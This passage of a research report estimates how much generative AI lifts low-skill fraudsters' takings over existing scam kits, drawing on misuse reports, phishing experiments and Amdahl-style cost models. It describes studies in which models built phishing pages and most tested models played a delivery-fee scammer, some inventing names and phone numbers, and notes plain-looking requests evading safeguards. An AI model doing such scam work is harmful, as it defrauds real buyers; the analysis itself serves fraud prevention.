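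OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described another Cambodian network, which generated pictures of trading and gambling platforms and forged stock-purchase confirmations. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead. OpenAI could not verify the victims' losses in this case or in the cases of the law firms and the dating agency, because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

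Microsoft's *AI-powered deception* (2025) reports that scammers use AI to create whole shopping sites, with invented histories, reviews and testimonials, in minutes rather than days or weeks. It also describes customer service chatbots that stall buyers so that they take longer to ask their banks for a refund. The report covers fake shops more directly than the other sources, but in the least detail. Trend Micro also reports that scammers have advertised non-existent products with AI-written reviews.

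Neither company gives a count of such shops, and Microsoft names no example. In its comparison, Microsoft also seems to assume that fraudsters previously built each site from scratch, which the large Japanese groups did not.

### Typical cases and notable ones

Companies choose which cases to publish, which affects how powerful AI appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which makes Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic states that these cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. They include a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Anthropic (2025) described a shop for stolen card details and services selling synthetic identities, all of which used AI.

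Anthropic reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hughes and colleagues on hacking, arguing that AI has closed much of the gap between well-funded state hackers and individuals. In one of its examples, a French-speaking criminal used automated tools to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other credentials, and also developed an online shop for stolen card data.

Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic describes the people who got the most out of AI, while Hughes and colleagues describe users of open forums, many of whom got little from it. It is also unclear from Anthropic's cases how skilled these people were before they used Claude. If AI does make hacking easier for novices, fake shops could benefit indirectly, because the Japanese groups got their visitors by hacking other people's websites.

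A company also sees only its own users. These reports would miss a review broker who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, or one whose requests looked like ordinary marketing, as a request for fifty thank-you notes for a garage-door company might. Outsiders can't easily check what the companies missed because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, AI companies such as Anthropic and Google generally do not publish the data behind their reports.

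All of this evidence also predates the most capable AI agents now on sale. The Dread data ends in January 2026, the forum data in July and Anthropic's cases in August. Anthropic found no scams or hacking that used its strongest models of that period, Claude Fable and Mythos. An agent would probably need a model at least that good to run a fake shop from start to finish.

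## How much does AI help a low-skill fraudster beyond existing scam tooling?

Nobody appears to have measured how much more money a low-skill fraudster takes with generative AI than with the templates, brokers and hired labour he could already buy. In the closest experiments, AI helps a lot when people have little else to work with, but much less when they already have good material. A rough cost model suggests that AI lets the operator of an ordinary fake shop do about 10% more on the same budget, but could more than double the reach of a scheme that pays people to talk to victims.

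### The same person and the same budget

In a fair test, researchers would give each novice the same budget and number of weeks, then randomly choose which of them may also use AI. All of them could buy a shop template, hire a review broker and pay for adverts. The uplift, *U*, would be the average amount taken by novices with AI, after refunds and chargebacks, divided by the average for those without it.

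Random assignment matters because more ambitious fraudsters might otherwise choose AI more often, and they would probably have earned more even without it.

Researchers can't let volunteers defraud real shoppers, so they have measured single steps of a scam, such as making a page or getting someone to click a link. The one set of experiments that measured sales took place in a legitimate business.

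### What the nearest experiments found

Mishra and Varshney (2025), in *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, randomly split 30 first-year students with no web-development experience into two groups and asked them to make a phishing email and a matching login page in a laboratory. All 15 students with AI finished, taking about three hours on average. Only 3 of the 15 with ordinary internet access finished, and students in that group spent about seven hours each.

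The gap is far too large to be chance, but the baseline was weak. The students without AI could look up tutorials and free code, but nobody gave them a finished kit, which is what a fraudster would buy. AI mostly helped the other students by producing a page that looked right, and a template does that too. Nobody lost any money, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 15 finished attempts would have earned more than the three.

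An older study shows that AI's measured advantage depends on the baseline. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent different kinds of phishing email to 101 people. An ordinary scam email got 12% of recipients to click its link. Emails that an AI tool researched and wrote unaided got 54%, or 4.5 times the rate, and emails written by human experts also got 54%.

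A low-skill fraudster can sometimes reuse an expert's work. The experts in the study wrote a single phishing email for a whole group of students and researchers, and anyone who obtained it could have sent it again. The AI tool wrote a separate email for each person, which is more useful when the targets have little in common. The researchers calculated that this could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences, but that figure comes from an economic model, not the experiment.

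AI has also outperformed people in longer conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. They complied with the AI's requests 46% of the time and with the human's 18% of the time. With so few volunteers, the size of the difference is uncertain, and most fake shops never hold a conversation that long.

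The best evidence on sales comes from a large online marketplace where shoppers around the world buy directly from manufacturers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments there between September 2023 and June 2024, involving millions of users and products. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by about 2% to 3%. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised them by 16.3% compared with no live help. AI had no detectable effect on sales in some of the advertising experiments. Inexperienced shoppers responded most, and a fake shop might want those customers.

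These sellers had real products and the platform's reputation behind them. An unknown fake shop may gain more from polished text because it has nothing else to recommend it, or less because it already uses descriptions copied from a good shop. The results come from early AI systems. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform, and a third worked there.

| Experiment | What people had without AI | What the researchers measured | *U* |
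|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Varshney | Ordinary internet access | Students who finished the task | 5 |
| Heiding and colleagues | An ordinary scam email | Clicks on a link | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues | An expert's email | Clicks on a link | 1 |
| Gressel and colleagues | A human chat partner | Compliance with requests | 2.6 |
| Fang and colleagues, chatbot | No live help before purchase | Sales | 1.16 |
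| Fang and colleagues, product descriptions | The platform's usual descriptions | Sales | 1.02 to 1.03 |

The ratios are not directly comparable, because a click is worth much less than a sale. But the effects were smallest where AI replaced something that already worked, and a fraudster with a scam kit usually has tools that work.

### A simple cost model

Suppose AI can do a share *f* of the work in a scheme, measured by cost, and makes that work *s* times cheaper. The rest of the cost stays the same, so the new cost, as a share of the old one, is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. Computer engineers use this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

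The table uses illustrative inputs.

| Share of cost that AI can do (*f*) | Work 10 times cheaper | Work 100 times cheaper | Work free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 70% |
| 60% | 46.0% | 40.6% | 40% |

The savings depend much more on how many tasks AI can take over (down a column) than on how cheaply it does each one (across a row). Once AI does a task for a tenth of the old price, an even cheaper model saves little more.

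The model can also estimate uplift, because cheaper shops and reviews let the operator buy more of them on the same budget. With *f* at 10% and *s* at 100, he can buy 1/0.901, or 1.11 times as many, and with *f* at 60%, 2.46 times as many. If AI also makes each shop earn more, those figures rise in proportion. The 16.3% gain from the marketplace's chatbot would raise 1.11 to 1.29.

These estimates generously assume that the operator can find customers for every extra shop at the same price. But the model leaves out anyone who could not have run the scheme without AI.

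### How much of each scheme can AI do?

How much AI helps with a review campaign depends on who posts the reviews. Amazon sellers who recruit shoppers already get the review text as part of the deal. AI could help with the messages to recruits, but the overall benefit is probably close to zero.

An operator who posts his own Google reviews saves more. Typing a thousand reviews takes about 33 hours, or $333 of work at an assumed $10 an hour. If he also buys 250 accounts at $2 each and spends 17 hours posting, for another $667, writing is a third of the total cost, and AI cuts that total to 67% of what it was. The assumption that AI text costs a hundredth as much as typing is about right here, since the text would cost roughly $3 at the middle price used earlier.

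The price of a ready-made site limits how much a fake-shop operator can save by building one with AI. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese marketplace. If a shop template cost about as much and the operator spent another $1,800 on adverts, web addresses and payment accounts, the template would make up about 10% of the total. That share would be smaller if the operator used the template for several shops or copied a real shop for free.

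A ghost store needs more material of its own, such as portraits of the owners and a family history. If a photographer, a writer and an actor would have cost $600 out of a total of $2,000, *f* would be 30%. That is probably too high for most operators, who would have stolen the photographs rather than paying for them.

Inventing a tradesman takes almost no text, and in the alleged Premium Home Service scheme, more than 90 call-centre agents did most of the known work. *f* might be 5% if AI only writes the listings and reviews, but 60% is plausible if it also answers the phone.

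| Scheme | Illustrative *f* | Cost left, with *s* at 100 | What the same budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by recruited shoppers | 0% | 100% | 1.00 times as much |
| Google reviews posted by the operator | 33% | 67.0% | 1.49 times |
| Fake shop from a template | 10% | 90.1% | 1.11 times |
| Ghost store with its own story | 30% | 70.3% | 1.42 times |
| Fictitious tradesman, people answer calls | 5% | 95.1% | 1.05 times |
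| Fictitious tradesman, AI answers calls | 60% | 40.6% | 2.46 times |

Cutting labor costs doesn't always raise profit much. Premium Home Service would have spent about $1.1 million a year on 90 agents, assuming each cost $1,000 a month. It took in more than $79 million over six years, or about $13 million a year, according to KARE 11's data. Free call handling would therefore have saved the company about 8% of its revenue. The saving would matter far more to a beginner who could never have hired 90 people.

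### The case for a large uplift

A fraudster who speaks little English, has never designed a web page and doesn't know where criminals sell scam kits can ask an ordinary chatbot, in his own language, to build an online shop. He can give each shop its own name, look and history, whereas earlier operators pasted new brand names into one template. When a platform removes a shop, he can have another ready the same day. These requests need not look suspicious, so the chatbot's safeguards may not stop him.

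In April 2025, Microsoft claimed that AI had started to lower the technical skill needed for fraud, and that building a shop now took minutes instead of days or weeks. The $4 billion figure in its report covers all fraud attempts against Microsoft and its customers that the company stopped in a year, whether or not they involved AI.

Later statements put more weight on labour. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that a scam used to need trained people to hold each conversation, which limited how many victims it could target at once. It says this labour was the expensive part of running a scam, and that with AI it no longer is.

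The financial evidence for a large uplift comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis also found that the average loss rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to AI.

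This is the closest anyone has come to comparing how much scammers make with and without AI, but the scammers chose whether to buy it. Large gangs can spend more on tools of every kind and would make more than small ones anyway. The group without AI payments may also include many scams that used a free chatbot or paid for one by card.

The same testimony shows how misleading this type of comparison can be. Scams that used phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that used social media accounts bought in bulk took 238 times as much. That doesn't mean a beginner who buys a kit will earn 688 times more. If these ratios did measure the effect of each tool, the existing tools would matter far more than AI.

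AI-linked scams also appear to have reached more people rather than persuading each one to pay more. Their median takings were $4,838 a day, from an average of 35.1 payments, or about $138 a payment. The other scams took $518 a day from 3.89 payments, or about $133 each. These per-payment amounts are rough because they divide a median by an average.

### Testing the three advantages

The student experiment supports the claim that AI helps beginners get started. However, Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on criminal forums got more from ready-made scripts than from AI, and shop builders such as Shopify were already easy to use. If AI had brought in many new fraudsters, complaints should also have risen sharply, but reports of online-shopping fraud to the FTC rose only about 5% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

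AI more plausibly helps people who write poor English. Sellers in the Facebook groups turned away foreign reviewers partly because their English revealed that they were foreign, and AI has largely solved that problem. On the marketplace that Fang and colleagues studied, AI translation of live chats raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%, a useful but modest gain. Those customers were talking to honest sellers, and their earlier translation may already have been adequate.

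Shoppers should find it harder to recognise shops as copies of each other when the shops look different. Investigators would lose one clue, but they could still trace the shops through shared accounts and servers, as they did in the Japanese and Malwarebytes cases.

The benefit of replacing shops faster depends on how long each shop lasts. Suppose an operator takes two days to rebuild a shop by hand and one hour with AI. If each shop survives for 30 days, AI gives him about 7% more selling time. If each survives for three days, it gives him 64% more. But an operator with a template might need only four hours without AI, in which case AI gives him only 4% more selling time even when shops last three days.

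Microsoft's claim may therefore be accurate for a complete beginner's first shop, but it exaggerates the gain for the second, which he can copy from the first.

### The case for a small uplift

Phishing kits already make a fraudster's pages cheap, varied and easy to replace. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes kits that come with several imitation sites, so a criminal can easily switch from a bank to an email service. The kits also update their pages when the real site changes, and check visitors before showing them the fake page. An AI-generated page has none of these functions unless someone adds them.

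Lighthouse, a Chinese-language service that Burns Koven describes as "phishing for dummies", offers hundreds of templates and helps customers set up web addresses. In 20 days, criminals used it to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites, which attracted well over a million potential victims, or perhaps five or six per site. The service clearly gave these criminals plenty of web pages.

Microsoft's report fits this view better than its claim about minutes and weeks suggests. The company was blocking about 1.6 million bot attempts to sign up for accounts every hour, so criminals were putting great effort into getting accounts. The report also describes a group that posed as technical support to get into people's computers, and Microsoft saw no sign that the group used AI.

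The most systematic test of AI's advice to criminals also points to a small effect. Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models and found that 88.5% of responses offered no material a fraudster could use and 67.5% were no better than a web search. They concluded that the models gave "relatively minimal uplift". Models with their safeguards removed gave more help, with 22.5% of their responses containing ready-to-use material.

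This evidence applies less to fake shops than it seems to. The evaluation tested only text, used models that are now at least a year old, and relied on experts to judge what a search would have found. Its scenarios also involved requests for help with recognisable crimes, which models often refuse, whereas the operator of a fake shop can ask for an ordinary product description.

The low price of scam kits is also weaker evidence that AI adds little when the fraudster doesn't already have a kit. A beginner has to know that kits exist, find a seller and trust the seller not to cheat them, whereas millions of people already have a chatbot on their phones. The case for a small uplift is therefore weaker for people who have no contact with other fraudsters than for those who do, and none of these studies observed people without such contacts.

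The limits set by traffic, accounts and payments are harder to dismiss. Most shops still have to pay for visitors, and Sundriyal and colleagues found little sign on the forum they studied that AI was helping with banks or money laundering. An operator who can attract only a hundred buyers before his payment account closes gains little from a hundred extra shops.

### When an agent runs the whole conversation

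An AI agent can raise *f* by taking over tasks that once needed a person. The clearest test is *I Do Intend to Deliver*, in which Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, had ten current models run a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions described the task plainly, without the word "scam" or any trick to get round the models' safeguards.

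Each model held 120 conversations with buyers played by the same model. The buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%, usually within three or four turns. Running both sides cost about 1.5 cents per conversation. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. The other eight models played the seller in almost every conversation, so a fraudster could choose whichever complied most often.

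The buyers were language models that wanted the furniture and knew they were in a simulation, and Squire points out that real people may behave very differently. The study also had no human sellers, so it shows that AI will do this work but not that it does so better than a person. Earlier research that Squire cites found that voice agents could carry out common phone scams from start to finish, which matters for the fictitious tradesman.

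Buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the scam. Some models convinced such buyers by inventing a name and phone number. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. But buyers in the experiment could not make phone calls, and the numbers were all fictional. A real buyer who called one would have reached nobody, so the fraudster would need a working phone line to answer the call.

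By lowering the cost of conversations with buyers, AI could make some very small scams profitable for the first time. Suppose one buyer in a hundred pays $35, so the average conversation brings in 35 cents. A person who spends ten minutes on each conversation, at an assumed $6 an hour, costs $1, so the scam loses money. An AI agent that costs 1.5 cents per conversation leaves a profit of 33.5 cents. This is a strong argument that AI gives low-skill fraudsters a large uplift, because the old tooling could not have made that scam profitable.

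The operator still needs an account on the marketplace. If an account costs $20 and reaches 50 buyers before the site closes it, each conversation costs 40 cents more, and the agent loses money too. Scammers told Gressel and colleagues that they paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media profile. At Squire's prices, $70 would pay for more than 4,600 conversations.

AI could cut costs further in romance-baiting, where most of the work is talking to victims, than in fake shops, which have far less conversation to automate. Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one romance-baiting operation of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them found and befriended victims, which AI can do. If costs were proportional to staff numbers, AI that did this work at a hundredth of the cost would cut the operation's total costs to about 14% of their current level. The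 actual saving would probably be smaller, because managers, money launderers and equipment cost more than trafficked workers.

Agents would help low-skill fraudsters more with fake shops if they could also reliably open accounts, place adverts and move money. They can already fill in the forms, but they can't supply the verified identity, payment history or deposit that platforms and banks ask for. If fraudsters could reliably use AI to pass identity checks, *f* would rise sharply for every scheme in the table.

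Until then, automation makes fraudsters more dependent on the parts it can't supply. For example, AI might cut $60 of a scheme's $100 cost to 60 cents, leaving $40 for accounts, adverts and payments. If a platform doubled the cost of those, the total would rise from $40.60 to $80.60, almost doubling. Without AI, the same measure would have raised it from $100 to $140.
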